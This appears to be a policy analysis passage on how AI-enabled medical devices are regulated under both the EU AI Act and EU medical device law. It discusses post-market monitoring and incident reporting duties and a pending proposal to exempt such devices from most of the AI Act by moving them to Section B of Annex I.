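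OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that a manufacturer that runs one monitoring system for both the AI Act and EU medical device law must fully cover the requirements of each. It would keep its trend reports and clinical follow-up and add, for example, checks on interaction with other AI systems. It would also need a separate procedure for breaches of fundamental rights, the only incidents it has to report under Article 73 of the AI Act.

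The Omnibus nearly ended the overlap between device law and the AI Act. According to Taylor Wessing, industry associations wanted device law alone to govern AI devices, and Parliament proposed moving them to Section B of Annex I, but the final compromise did not adopt this.

The same idea is still pending in another bill, the revision of the device rules that the Commission proposed in December 2025. One article would move both medical devices and diagnostic tests to Section B. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, reprints the wording. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* concludes that this would exempt AI devices from most of the Act. Parliament's health committee voted on the bill on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the same day, TÜV-Verband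 warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the move to Section B is still in the bill. TÜV-Verband represents German testing companies, which earn money from independent assessments, so it has an interest in strict rules.

There is a fair case for the move, because the device rules on periodic reports, trends and near misses are stricter than anything in Articles 72 and 73, and a manufacturer may follow one set of procedures better than two. But the device rules lack some of what the AI Act adds. Hospitals would no longer have a duty under Article 26 to monitor the system and tell the manufacturer about risks, and manufacturers would no longer have a right to a written agreement with the supplier of their AI model. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, notes that after a move to Section B, the AI Act's requirements would have become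 part of the general safety requirements of device law. Those requirements concern the product and its manufacturer, so a duty on hospitals would fit poorly among them.

Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report by the Council of the European Union, and must then reach agreement with the Council. The AI Act's high-risk duties are due to apply to devices from 2 August 2028. If the move becomes law and takes effect before then, Articles 72 and 73 will never apply to most devices.
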